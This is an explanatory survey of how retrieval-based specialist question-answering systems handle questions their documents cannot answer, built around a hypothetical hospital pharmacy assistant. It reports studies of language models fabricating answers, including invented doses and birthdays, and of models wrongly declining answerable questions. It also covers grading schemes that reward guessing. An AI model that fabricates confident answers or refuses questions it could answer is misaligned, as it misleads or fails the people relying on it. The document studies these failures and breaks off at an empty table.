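# When a specialist AI system's sources lack the answer: query expansion, fallback retrieval and declining to answer

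## How a specialist system answers, and what can be missing

A specialist question-answering system answers questions in one field, such as medicine, law, engineering or public services, from a fixed collection of documents or facts called its knowledge base. Many of these systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A program searches the knowledge base for passages that seem relevant and passes them to a language model, which writes the answer. An organisation can update the system by replacing documents, without retraining the model, and readers can check an answer against its source.

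When the knowledge base does not hold the answer, the search still returns passages, and the language model can usually write something plausible from them. The result is a fabricated answer, a false or unsupported answer presented as fact, which many papers call a hallucination. A system can avoid fabricated answers by declining to answer when it lacks grounds, but a system that declines readily also turns away people whose questions it could have answered. The practical question is how much usefulness the system loses for each fabricated answer it avoids, and who is affected by that loss.

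### A hospital pharmacy assistant

Suppose a hospital pharmacy sets up an assistant for nurses and doctors. Its knowledge base holds the hospital's drug list, its dosing protocols and the manufacturers' product labels. It receives 1,000 questions, of which 800 have an answer in those documents and 200 do not. These figures are invented, but *Answering Hospital Caregivers' Questions at Any Time* (Daniel, de Chevigny and colleagues, 2022) describes a real pharmacy chatbot for the staff of a Paris hospital group.

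For *Clinical questions in primary care* (2022), Viegas Dias, Jasmins and colleagues collected 206 usable questions from doctors at two Lisbon practices and found answers to 191 of them (92.7%) in online clinical resources. They found no answer to the other 15 within the half-hour limit on each search, a much smaller share than one in five. But they could search several large clinical reference works, guideline databases and the journal literature. A hospital's own files are much smaller, so a larger share of unanswered questions is plausible, though the 200 is still not an estimate.

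In one of the 200 questions, a nurse asks what dose of the antibiotic meropenem to give an adult on continuous dialysis. The documents contain the ordinary adult dose, a table of lower doses for patients with weak kidneys, and the dialysis dose of a different antibiotic, but not the dose the nurse needs.

### From documents to an answer

*Seven Failure Points When Engineering a Retrieval Augmented Generation System* (Barnett, Kurniawan and colleagues, 2024) divides the work into indexing, which happens before anyone asks a question, and querying. During indexing, the program splits each document into passages and stores them. Short passages can separate a dose from the condition attached to it, and long ones bring in irrelevant text. For a test built on 700 US drug labels, *FDARxBench* (Xiong, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) splits the text at section headings, which gives about 46 passages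 per label.

When a question arrives, the program scores the passages against it. The standard word-based method is BM25, which adds up a contribution from each word *t* that the question *q* shares with the passage *d*:

$$\text{score}(q,d)=\sum_{t\in q}\text{IDF}(t)\cdot\frac{f(t,d)\,(k_1+1)}{f(t,d)+k_1\left(1-b+b\,|d|/L\right)}$$

Here *f(t,d)* is the number of times the word occurs in the passage, |*d*| is the passage's length and *L* is the average passage length. IDF gives rare words a large weight, so "meropenem" counts for far more than "dose". The constant *k*₁ limits the gain from repeating a word, and *b* limits the gain from a passage's length.

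Embedding search uses a neural network to turn the question and each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that represents meaning. The program then compares the lists, often by the cosine of the angle between them. It can match "renal" with "kidney", which BM25 cannot. Hybrid systems add the BM25 and embedding scores.

Researchers compare search methods with two main measures. Recall@k is the share of a question's relevant passages that appear among the first k results. nDCG@10 gives credit for each relevant passage in the first ten results, with less credit for lower places. It then divides the total by what a perfect ordering would score, so the best possible score is 1.

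Velev and Spitz (2026) compared 33 methods in *A Systematic Multi-Domain Evaluation of Document Retrievers*. On a benchmark of 14 datasets, BM25 reached an nDCG@10 of 0.427 and the best embedding model reached 0.612, though BM25 was the fastest method overall. Matching exact words seems to work well on drug labels. For questions that need one section of the label, Xiong and colleagues measured a recall@5 of 0.748 for BM25, 0.676 for a small embedding model and 0.760 for an equal mix of the two.

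Many systems then re-rank the top candidates with a slower model that examines each one together with the question. In a test on 300 scientific claims, Tatar and Şener (2026), in *Probabilistic Relevance Decisions for Semantic Retrieval*, raised nDCG@10 from 0.641 to 0.780 by re-ranking the first 50 results. They also note that a re-ranker cannot recover a document that the first search left out.

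Finally, the program puts the question and the best k passages, often five or ten, into the model's prompt, and the model writes an answer. The model also has parametric knowledge, which is what it learned in training and can state without retrieved text. Instructing the model to use only the passages makes it less likely to draw on that knowledge but does not prevent it.

### Why the search always finds something

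A top-k search returns the k highest-scoring passages, even if all of them score poorly. Embedding search gives every passage a score, so it always fills all k places. BM25 gives a score of zero to a passage that shares no words with the question, but words like "dose" and "adult" appear throughout a pharmacy's files, so it can fill all k places too.

For the meropenem question, the top five will include the ordinary dose, the table for patients with weak kidneys and the dialysis dose of the other antibiotic, all of which look relevant. The model may well take a figure from the table, so the nurse sees a precise dose with a citation to a real hospital document. That dose may be too low, because the dialysis machine clears the drug from the blood.

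A high score is weak evidence that a passage contains an answer, which limits the obvious remedy of setting a minimum score. *NONSENSE* (2026) started from a meaningless string, changed one character at a time and kept each change that brought the string closer to a question in embedding space, rejecting any string that contained the question's own words. In 32 of 35 pairings of a dataset with a search model, the resulting gibberish scored above the best relevant passage. An optimiser produced these strings on purpose, and no hospital stores text like them. *Semantically Similar, Yet Not Answerable* (2026) reports a more ordinary case, in which embedding models reliably found the right group of data tables but often did little better than chance at picking the one table that answered the question.

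Better ranking would not remove the problem either. If k is five and only one passage answers the question, even an ideal search returns four surplus passages, and in *Dynamic Context Selection for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) surplus passages made the answers worse. If no passage answers the question, all five are surplus. *Beyond Top-K* (2026) includes five questions that its source document could not answer; the system with embedding search answered four of them anyway, and the one with BM25 answered two. Five questions are too few to rank the methods, but they show that both can fail this way.

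The usual measures don't detect it either. Recall is the share of relevant passages that a search engine retrieves, and the pharmacy's 200 absent-answer questions have no relevant passages, so recall is undefined for them.

### Cases that look alike from outside

A nurse who gets a bad answer cannot tell what went wrong. It could have several causes, and better searching fixes only some of them.

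| Case | In the pharmacy | Would a better search of the same documents cure it? |
|---|---|---|
| Absent answer | No document has the meropenem dose for continuous dialysis | No |
| Retrieval miss | A protocol has the dose, but under the word "haemofiltration" | Yes |
| Partial answer | A page has the advice to adjust the dose, without a figure | Only if another passage has the figure |
| Outdated or conflicting sources | Two editions of a protocol have different doses | Sometimes, if the passages carry dates and the current edition is there |
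| False premise | The nurse asks how many meropenem tablets to give, but the drug comes only as an injection | No, though it may find the fact that corrects the nurse |
| Question outside the scope | A visitor asks about parking charges | No |

The absent answer and the retrieval miss are the hardest pair to tell apart, because both can leave the model with the same unhelpful passages. Papers also disagree on what "missing content" means. Barnett and colleagues use it for a question that the documents cannot answer, whereas *Engineering the RAG Stack* (2026) uses it for information that is in the knowledge base but that the search fails to find.

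Retrieval misses are common enough to matter. The best hybrid search on the drug labels reached a recall@10 of 0.808 for questions about one section. If the pharmacy's search did equally well, and each question needed a single passage, about 150 of the 800 answerable questions would reach the model without that passage. Adding the 200 questions whose answers are absent from the sources makes 350 without an adequate passage, and better searching could help with fewer than half of them. The estimate of 150 is probably too high, because drug labels repeat facts and another passage may contain the answer. However, Barnett and colleagues also list failures that occur after a successful search, when the program drops the right passage to save space or the model fails to extract the answer from it.

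A partial answer in a source can mislead a model because it is true. In *CLADE*, Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026) give the example of a question about which disease lovastatin treats. The expected answer is familial hyperlipidemia, but the retrieved page names only the broader family, hyperlipidemia. They tested three small open models on multiple-choice questions of this kind, all of which included an option to decline. After adjusting for question difficulty, they found that the models declined 13.8 percentage points less often when pages named only the family than when pages named neither the disease nor its family. About half of the extra answers were wrong. To isolate the cause, the researchers edited pages that did name the disease. The models declined 17.4 points less often when the disease's name was replaced with the family's name than when the sentence naming the disease was deleted.

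For such questions, a different source can help when more searching of the same pages does not. A disease catalogue that lists the members of each family contained the right answer for 98.5% of 410 test facts when the researchers supplied the right family. The share fell to 19.8% when a program found the family by matching the names on the drug's page, and to 30.0% when a model chose it.

An outdated passage can also look complete. Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, discuss the number of food allergens that US labels must declare, which has been nine since sesame was added in 2023. A page from 2022 would support a definite answer that is now wrong. They call context sufficient when it contains enough information for a definite answer, and they count contradictory passages as insufficient. An old page retrieved without a newer one shows no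 contradiction, so somebody has to keep the documents current.

When a question rests on a false premise, the system should correct the premise. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of asking whether winged leopards fly faster than birds, and accepts the reply that leopards have no wings. Questions outside the system's scope are usually easier to spot than questions whose answers are missing from the sources, because a question about parking charges resembles nothing in a dosing protocol, whereas the meropenem question resembles much of it.

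Sometimes the user's question leaves out a detail needed to answer it. The test set in *Can I Take Another Dose?* (2026) includes a question from someone who took 500 mg of paracetamol without enough relief and wants to take another 500 mg. Whether that is safe depends on the time since the first dose, which only the user knows. Other questions have no agreed answer anywhere, and *AbstentionBench* (2025) separates these from questions that lack a detail. If nobody has studied a dose, for example, searching more sources will not produce an answer.

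### What the system can do

Query expansion adds words, rewordings or even a made-up answer to the question before the search. For a made-up answer, a language model drafts an imaginary passage and the program looks for real ones that resemble it. Query expansion can fix the haemofiltration miss, but when the sources lack the answer, it only retrieves different passages that are related to the question but don't answer it.

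Fallback retrieval is a second search that the system runs when the first finds too little. It can search broader material, such as summaries of whole groups of documents, or another source, such as a national drug reference. The drug reference may well have the meropenem dose, but the hospital's pharmacists may never have checked it.

The system can also answer from parametric knowledge, which is what the model learned in training. This is quick but leaves the nurse no passage to check. On the drug labels, ten models from 2024 to early 2026 answered on average 22% of the single-section questions correctly from memory, compared with roughly 80% when Xiong and colleagues gave them the right passages.

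The natural response to the paracetamol question is to ask the user for the missing information, but systems rarely do this. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), research agents given vague questions mostly went ahead without noticing that anything was missing, and those that noticed usually stated an assumption and carried on.

The remaining option is to decline and pass the question to a human. Daniel and colleagues note that many staff questions are simple and repetitive, while others need a pharmacist's expertise. With a handover, the nurse eventually gets an answer, but it takes up the pharmacist's time and the wait may be long at night.

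Declining for lack of knowledge is different from refusing a harmful request. If someone asks how to poison a patient unnoticed, the system should refuse even if its documents give the toxic dose. Tests can confuse the two. Peng, Choubey and colleagues (2024), in *Unanswerability Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, observe that a Disney chatbot will probably turn away a question about committing a financial crime simply because its documents do not cover the subject, so the response does not show whether the chatbot is safe. They therefore write harmful test requests on subjects the knowledge base covers.

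Over-refusal is the error of declining a question that the system could have answered correctly. With the whole drug label in the prompt, the ten models wrongly declined an average of 17.4% of the answerable single-section questions and answered 3.4% of the unanswerable ones. Claude Opus 4.6 wrongly declined fewer answerable questions (11.1%) but answered more of the unanswerable ones (22.6%). At the average rates, the pharmacy's system would wrongly decline about 139 of its 800 answerable questions and fabricate about 7 answers. At Claude's rates, it would decline about 89 and fabricate about 45, so it would answer 50 more of the answerable questions, though not all of them correctly, and fabricate 38 more answers. The test's unanswerable questions were fairly easy to recognise, since each contained a medical term that appears nowhere in the label.

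### What different kinds of evidence can show

Whether 50 extra replies are worth 38 fabrications depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If that harm can be given figures, researchers can use theory to calculate when declining becomes the better choice. In controlled experiments, they change one part of a system and hold the rest fixed, which lets them identify causes. However, they often write the unanswerable questions themselves, and real users may ask other things. Audits of products measure what customers receive, but auditors usually lack access to the component that failed. Court filings and other case records can show that a fabricated answer caused trouble on a particular occasion, but they can't be used to calculate a rate because harmless and unnoticed errors leave no record. User studies are needed to find out how people react when a system declines or sounds unsure,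 and whether they then look elsewhere.

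## Theory: when declining is better than answering

### The reject rule

To weigh extra replies against extra fabrications, give each outcome a score. A correct answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *c* points, so *c* is the number of correct answers it takes to make up for one wrong one. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, giving it earns on average

$$p\cdot 1-(1-p)\cdot c$$

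points. That is more than the 0 points for declining whenever

$$p>\frac{c}{1+c}$$

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good, *c* is 1 and the system should answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm, *c* is 9 and the system should answer only when it is more than 90% likely to be right.

The rule goes back to C. K. Chow, who studied machines for recognising printed characters and published its best-known form in 1970. Work in this tradition usually assigns a penalty of 1 to an error and a smaller penalty *d* to declining. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) sets out this form, in which the system answers only if *p* exceeds 1 − *d*, so *d* = 0.2 gives a threshold of 0.8. The two versions agree when *d* = 1/(1 + *c*), so *d* = 0.2 corresponds to *c* = 4.

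We can use the rule to decide whether the 50 extra replies the pharmacy gets from Claude Opus 4.6, compared with the average model, are worth the 38 extra fabrications. If nine in ten of those replies are right, the pharmacy gains about 45 correct answers and 43 wrong ones, including the fabrications. Claude's behaviour is then better than the average model's only if *c* is below about 1, and few people would put the harm of a wrong dose that low.

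Declining can deserve a score *v* other than zero, which makes the threshold (*c* + *v*)/(1 + *c*). If a nurse would have to wait for a pharmacist at night, declining might score −0.2, and the threshold for *c* = 9 falls from 0.90 to 0.88. If a pharmacist answers the phone at once during the day and is nearly always right, declining might score 0.8, and the threshold rises to 0.98, so the same assistant should decline more readily than at night.

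A harder problem is that *p* usually has to be estimated. Chow's derivation assumes that the probabilities are fully known. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) points out that in real problems they seldom are. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) considers the rule inappropriate for confidence scores estimated from data. If a model reports 95% confidence on questions that it gets right 70% of the time, then at *c* = 9 it will answer them all and lose an average of 2 points per question.

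The system only needs to determine whether *p* is above or below the threshold. If the threshold is 0.8, it answers at a *p* of 0.88 just as it would at 0.96. A developer can therefore take any confidence score, even a badly scaled one, and use questions with known answers to find the level above which the model is right often enough.

### Coverage and the risk-coverage curve

A deployed system applies one cut-off to many questions. Coverage is the share of questions that it answers, and selective accuracy is the share of those answers that are correct. Many papers use selective risk instead, which is the error rate among answered questions, or one minus selective accuracy. Geifman and El-Yaniv, in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), treat the system as a pair of functions. The first, *f*, produces an answer to a question *x*. The second, *g*, is 1 if the system shows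 that answer and 0 if it declines. Then

$$\text{coverage}=\mathbb{E}[g(x)],\qquad \text{selective risk}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[\ell(f(x),y)\,g(x)]}{\mathbb{E}[g(x)]}$$

where *y* is the correct answer and the loss ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one.

Raising the cut-off lowers coverage and, if the confidence score is informative, the error rate too. The risk-coverage curve plots the error rate against coverage, and *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) traces it to a 2010 paper by El-Yaniv and Wiener. To choose a point on the curve, a developer can set a maximum error rate and maximise coverage, as a hospital presumably would, or set a minimum coverage and minimise the error rate.

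*Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) gives an empirical curve. It ranks medical questions by the gap between a model's probabilities for its two most likely answers, then reports the error rate on the most confident 20%, 40% and so on. The table shows the results for Qwen, an open model from Alibaba, on English questions. The last three columns are calculated from the paper's error rates.

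| Answered, per 100 questions | Wrong, among those answered | Wrong, among the last 20 added | Score at c = 1 | Score at c = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9.8% | 9.8% | +16.1 | +0.4 |
| 40 | 21.7% | 34% | +22.6 | −46.8 |
| 60 | 30.8% | 49% | +23.0 | −124.8 |
| 80 | 38.6% | 62% | +18.2 | −228.8 |
| 100 | 43.9% | 65% | +12.2 | −339.0 |

At *c* = 1, the best of these settings answers 60 questions. At *c* = 9, the best setting answers 20 and barely breaks even. The overall error rate is a poor guide to where to stop. With 80 questions answered, 61% of the answers are correct, which is above the 50% threshold for *c* = 1, but only 38% of the last 20 are correct, so answering them lowers the score.

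How much declining helps depends on how well the model's confidence tracks its correctness. On a separate set of Arabic questions, Qwen's error rate fell only from 57.0% to 35.4% as coverage dropped to 20%. At *c* = 9, declining every question would do better than any of the five settings on this set.

### What a check is worth to the pharmacy

Suppose the pharmacy's assistant answers all 1,000 questions. If it gets 90% of the 800 answerable ones right and fabricates an answer to each of the other 200, it gives 720 correct answers and 280 wrong ones.

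Suppose the assistant also checks whether the passages contain the answer, and this check is right 93% of the time on both kinds of question. Rashtchian and Juan report about that accuracy for an automatic test of sufficient context. The check lets through 744 of the 800 answerable questions and 14 of the 200 others. If its mistakes are unrelated to the model's, about 670 of the 744 answers are correct and 74 are wrong. Including the 14 fabrications, the assistant gives 88 wrong answers, and it declines 242 questions. Coverage falls from 100% to 76%, while selective accuracy rises from 72% to 88%.

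The check costs 50 correct answers and prevents 192 wrong ones. The total score is 720 − 280*c* without it and 669.6 − 88.4*c* with it, so the check pays once

$$c>\frac{50.4}{191.6}\approx 0.26$$

Declining the 242 questions was better than answering them if a wrong answer is more than about a quarter as bad as a correct one is good. The reject rule gives the same figure. The assistant would have answered 50 of the questions correctly, or 21%, and *c*/(1 + *c*) is 0.21 when *c* is 0.26.

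Declining to answer benefits patients by keeping 192 errors from reaching a ward, but it leaves pharmacists with 242 questions to handle. The documents had no answer to 186 of them. The nurses who asked the other 56 have to wait for answers that the assistant already had in its documents.

A check can improve the assistant's results and still leave it worse than declining every question. The assistant beats declining everything only while *c* is below about 7.6 with the check, or about 2.6 without it. A hospital that puts *c* at 9 should send every question to a pharmacist until it has a better check or a more accurate model.

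The break-even point depends heavily on how many questions lack an answer:

| Share of absent answers | Correct answers lost, per 1,000 | Wrong answers avoided, per 1,000 | Check pays when c exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63 | 7 | 9.0 |
| 1% | 62 | 16 | 3.8 |
| 5% | 60 | 53 | 1.1 |
| 10% | 57 | 99 | 0.57 |
| 20% | 50 | 192 | 0.26 |
| 40% | 38 | 376 | 0.10 |

If every question has an answer, the check only turns questions away at random, which helps only when *c* exceeds 9. Above that value, an assistant with 90% accuracy should not answer at all. If 7.3% of questions have no answer, the share that the Lisbon doctors' searches left unanswered, the break-even value of *c* is about 0.79. Test sets often contain far more unanswerable questions. When half the questions are unanswerable, the break-even value is 0.07, so a check that looks very useful on such a test set may not be worth using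 in a service whose documents cover nearly everything people ask.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Most tests of language models set *c* to zero. They give 1 point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so the threshold *c*/(1 + *c*) is also zero. Under such grading, any guess with some chance of being right, even a random birthday at one in 365, has a higher expected score than declining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this is why fabricated answers survive the later stages of training. When the researchers asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

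An invented example shows the effect on rankings. Model A answers 70 out of 100 questions correctly and declines the rest. Model B answers the same 70 correctly, guesses the rest and gets 3 of them right. Right-or-wrong grading puts B ahead by 73 to 70, although it has fabricated 27 answers. At *c* = 1, where each wrong answer loses one point, A leads by 70 to 46.

Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade this way. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but "I don't know" may score lower under its rubric than a fair reply that contains a fabrication. They conclude that new tests for hallucination will not help much while the main leaderboards keep rewarding guesses. They also note that the argument still applies to systems with retrieval, because the grading rewards a guess whenever the search fails to produce a confident answer.

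The paper also examines where the errors start. A model first learns to imitate a large body of text, which includes facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. For such facts, Kalai and colleagues prove that a well-calibrated model's error rate is at least roughly the share that appear only once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should be wrong about at least roughly 20% of birthdays. This is a reason to distrust parametric knowledge on obscure details, which specialists often ask about. But a whole system can still avoid fabrication, as the paper notes, for example by answering from a fixed list of questions and otherwise returning "I don't know".

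Their remedy is to state a confidence target *t* in the test's instructions, along with a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) for a wrong answer. This reverses the reject rule by deriving the penalty from the threshold. A target of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1 and a target of 0.9 gives a penalty of 9. (For 0.75 the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) Ideally the penalty would match the real harm of a wrong answer, but they consider that impractical because the harm varies by problem, application and user. Stating the target at least allows one model to be best at every level, whereas with an unstated penalty, whether a cautious or a bold model scores best depends on the marking scheme.

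Related work applies the argument to training rewards. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that rewarding confident, fluent text pushes models further towards fabrication. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had models state a confidence *q* with each answer and added a penalty, the Brier score, to the reward. The penalty is (1 − *q*)² when the answer is right and *q*² when it is wrong. A model that is right 60% of the time loses 0.24 on average by stating 60% and 0.40 by stating 100%, so the reward favours stating its true accuracy. The system still needs a way to decide from the stated confidence whether to decline.

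*Paper close reading*, a LessWrong post on the paper's abstract and introduction, questions how much the benchmarks explain. It observes that leading closed models fabricate much less than they used to, even though their benchmark scores keep rising. It also asks why a model could not learn to guess only in multiple-choice tests. Another reason for fabrication, the post suggests, is that human graders and reward models can mistake a plausible falsehood for the truth and reward it. In a trial described in the post, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 answered that they did not know Kalai's birthday. DeepSeek's newer model still made up dates, but stopped when the prompt offered "don't know" as an option. Guessing still raises the expected score under right-or-wrong grading, but these points weaken the paper's stronger claim that only a change in the main benchmarks can solve the problem.

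The proposal also assumes that a model can follow a stated penalty. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, put penalties from 0.1 to 100 in the prompt and found that models still answered almost everything. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models with a confidence target of 0.75. An instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average rate of declining from 20% to 91%. With that instruction in place, raising the target from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point, so the models were responding to the wording and not to the number. Larger models may do better. Moon reports that in a 2026 version of Kalai and colleagues' paper, four frontier models did decline more as the target rose, but at targets of 0.75 and 0.9 all four still scored worse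 than a system that declines everything.

An alternative is to take the decision away from the model. Wang and colleagues collected each model's stated confidence and applied the reject rule themselves. On a very hard exam with penalties of 10 or more, this improved the scores of all ten models in their table. However, all ten still scored below zero, so they would have done better by declining every question, which scores zero. Most of the models were far too confident, so the rule was correct but the probabilities it used were too high.

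### How conformal methods set the threshold

Conformal methods choose a threshold from data and attach a statistical guarantee to it, without trusting the model's confidence to be accurate. *When Environments Shift* (2026) gives the standard recipe, which works as follows for a question-answering system:

1. Collect *K* questions with known answers that played no part in building the system. This is the calibration set.
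2. Give each a nonconformity score, which is high when the system does badly. One choice is 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the correct answer.
3. Choose a tolerable failure rate δ and sort the scores from low to high. The threshold *C* is the score in position (*K* + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up.
4. For a new question, score every candidate answer and keep those that score no higher than *C*.

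With 199 calibration questions and δ = 0.1, *C* is the 180th lowest score. If the new question comes from the same source as the calibration questions, its correct answer's score is equally likely to take any of the 200 places when ranked with the calibration scores, so the chance that it is no higher than *C* is 180 in 200. The kept set therefore contains the correct answer at least 90% of the time, even if the model is poor, though a poor model will produce large sets. Conformal papers call this 90% "coverage", which is different from the share of questions answered.

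The guarantee holds on average over all questions. If fewer than one question in ten concerns dialysis, the kept set could miss the correct answer to every dialysis question and the guarantee would still hold. The kept set also can't contain the correct answer if none of the candidates is correct, so the developer has to make "no answer in the documents" a candidate and include questions that the documents don't answer in the calibration set.

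A nurse also needs a limit on the share of wrong answers among those the assistant gives, which this guarantee does not provide. Suppose the assistant answers only when the kept set has exactly one candidate. With δ = 0.1, up to 100 sets in 1,000 may miss the correct answer. If 400 sets have one candidate and all 100 misses are among them, a quarter of the answers nurses see are wrong even though the guarantee holds.

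*Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) draws this distinction and gives the condition that a system has to meet instead. Let *S*(λ) be 1 if the system answers at threshold λ and 0 if it declines, and let *Z*(λ) be 1 if it answers wrongly and 0 otherwise. A bound on errors over all questions requires the average of *Z* to be at most α. A bound on errors among answered questions requires

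$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[Z(\lambda)]}{\mathbb{E}[S(\lambda)]}\le\alpha,\quad\text{or equivalently}\quad \mathbb{E}[Z(\lambda)]-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}[S(\lambda)]\le 0$$

With its check, the pharmacy's assistant gives 88 wrong answers, which is 8.8% of all questions but 11.7% of those it answers. It would meet a 10% limit on wrong answers as a share of all questions, but not as a share of answered questions. A system can always meet the limit based on all questions by declining more of them.

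Several recent methods control the error rate among answered questions. The method in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) works with any uncertainty score. For each possible cut-off, it measures the error rate among the calibration questions that the system would answer, then calculates an upper confidence bound on that rate to allow for chance variation. It picks the most permissive cut-off whose bound is within the target error rate.

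Suppose the target error rate is 5% and there are 1,000 calibration questions. At one cut-off, the system answers 300 questions and gets 12 wrong. The observed error rate is 4%, but the 95% upper confidence bound is 6.4%, so the cut-off fails. At a stricter cut-off, the system answers 200 and gets 4 wrong. The bound is then about 4.5%, so this cut-off passes. A careful implementation also allows for having tried several cut-offs. Meeting the guarantee means giving a third fewer answers, though a larger calibration set would reduce that loss. *COIN* (2025) also relies on upper confidence bounds.

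*Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) offers guarantees on both the probability that the system answers and the probability that the answer is correct. In the paper's experiments, accuracy reached 75% among answered questions. By the reject rule, answers of that quality are worth giving as a group only if *c* is below 3. A conformal method can bound a system's errors, but it cannot improve the underlying answers.

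Other methods cut doubtful claims out of an answer instead of withholding all of it. *COIN* notes that this can also remove accurate and valuable claims and make the reply vague. For the meropenem question, such a method might keep the advice to adjust the dose in renal failure but remove every figure, leaving a nurse with an answer little better than a refusal.

### When real questions differ from the calibration set

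All these guarantees assume that the new questions resemble the calibration questions. The counting argument holds only if the new score is equally likely to take any place in the order, which isn't the case when the new questions are harder. This is a particular risk for specialist systems, because the easiest way to build a calibration set is to write questions from the documents, and users also ask questions that the documents don't answer.

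Suppose the pharmacists do that, so that every calibration question has an answer in the documents. They choose a cut-off at which the assistant answers three quarters of the questions and gets 5% of those answers wrong. In use, 200 of every 1,000 questions have no answer in the documents. The assistant answers 600 of the other 800 and gets 30 wrong, the expected 5%. If it also answers a quarter of the 200, it adds 50 fabricated answers. Now 80 of its 650 answers are wrong, or 12.3%, although the software hasn't changed.

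Moon measured a loss of this kind, using a recalibrated confidence threshold without a conformal guarantee. The threshold was meant to admit only answers with at least a 75% chance of being right. Moon set it with TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, and applied it to PopQA, which asks about both famous and obscure subjects. It let through 29% of the answers and scored worse than declining everything. When set with PopQA and applied to TriviaQA, the threshold was too cautious. Calibrating on questions easier than those in real use therefore leads to fabricated answers, and calibrating on harder ones leads to over-refusal. A trained selector may face the same problem. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), one had higher coverage and a lower error rate on TriviaQA than a calibrated confidence filter, but the paper does not treat this as evidence that the selector declines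 reliably across datasets.

The assumption can also fail because of retrieval. *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) concludes that a change in the questions requires recalibration, that a failed retrieval invalidates the premise about the evidence, and that a stricter threshold alone cannot make up for an unreliable scorer. A hospital that replaces its search engine or adds new protocols would also need to recalibrate, even if nurses keep asking the same questions.

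*Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) describes such changes as almost impossible to avoid in most real settings. One response is robust conformal prediction, which *When Environments Shift* also describes. This method seeks a guarantee for every set of questions within a chosen distance of the calibration set. The developer has to guess how far the questions will drift, and a larger guess makes the system decline more of them. Another response is to keep adjusting the threshold during use. The method in *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) does this from partial feedback, even when an adversary has chosen it. In a pharmacy, that feedback would have to come from people who check the assistant's answers, because a nurse who receives a plausible wrong dose may never discover the error.

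## Experiments on query expansion

Query expansion adds words that a relevant document is likely to contain. It is meant to prevent retrieval misses like the one in the pharmacy, where the nurse asks about "continuous dialysis" but the protocol uses the term "haemofiltration".

The idea is much older than language models. In relevance feedback, which J. J. Rocchio described in 1971, the user marks some of the first results as relevant or irrelevant and the program searches again. If the question *q* and each document *d* are lists of numbers, the new question is

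$$q'=\alpha q+\frac{\beta}{|R|}\sum_{d\in R}d-\frac{\gamma}{|N|}\sum_{d\in N}d$$

where *R* is the set of relevant results, *N* is the set of irrelevant ones, and α, β and γ are weights. If the nurse marks a page about haemofiltration and another antibiotic as relevant, the second search includes the word "haemofiltration". Few users bother to mark results, so many systems simply assume that the top few are relevant, a shortcut called pseudo-relevance feedback. When the documents don't contain the answer, those top results are all near misses, and the second search looks for more passages like them.

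A language model can supply the missing words without a first search, because its training data probably included the fact that haemofiltration is a form of continuous dialysis.

### Searching with an invented passage

Query2doc and HyDE (Hypothetical Document Embeddings), two widely used methods from 2023, use a language model to write a passage that answers the question, then search with that passage. *Hypothetical Documents or Knowledge Leakage?* (Yoon, Jung and colleagues, 2025) gives the steps of both.

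Query2doc, in its BM25 form, repeats the question *n* times and adds the invented passage *d*:

$$q^{+}=\text{concat}(q\times n,\;d)$$

Yoon and colleagues set *n* to 5. Without the repetition, a passage of 100 words would outweigh a question of ten. For the nurse's question, the model might write, "In adults on continuous renal replacement therapy such as haemofiltration, give meropenem 500 mg every 12 hours." The word "haemofiltration" brings up the right protocol. The dose is only a guess, but "500" is also a search term, so passages containing it rank slightly higher.

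HyDE works with embeddings. The model writes *N* passages, and the program searches with the average of the question's embedding, *g*(*q*), and those of the passages:

$$v=\frac{1}{N+1}\left(g(q)+\sum_{k=1}^{N}g(d_k)\right)$$

With one invented passage, the search starts halfway between the question and the passage. With eight, the question has a ninth of the weight, and some versions of the method leave the question out. The assumption is that an invented passage, even with errors in it, reads more like a real protocol than a nurse's question does, so its embedding should be closer to the real protocol's.

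Both methods use the invented passage only for searching, so the nurse never sees the guessed dose. But a wrong guess can lead the search to the wrong documents.

### When the model does not know the answer

Abe, Takeoka and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Query Expansion Fails for Unfamiliar and Ambiguous Queries*, tested how much query expansion depends on the model's own knowledge. They asked the model each question without any documents and sorted the questions by whether it answered correctly. They then measured how much expansion changed the search results in each group.

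They compared Query2doc with a method that adds keywords and one that only paraphrases the question. The table shows the change in nDCG@10, on a scale of 0 to 100, when Llama 3 8B, a small open model, wrote the expansions. Contriever is an embedding search model. Natural Questions and TriviaQA contain general-knowledge questions, MS MARCO contains web searches, and BioASQ contains biomedical questions.

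| Questions | Search | Query2doc, answer unknown | Query2doc, answer known | Paraphrase, answer unknown | Paraphrase, answer known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
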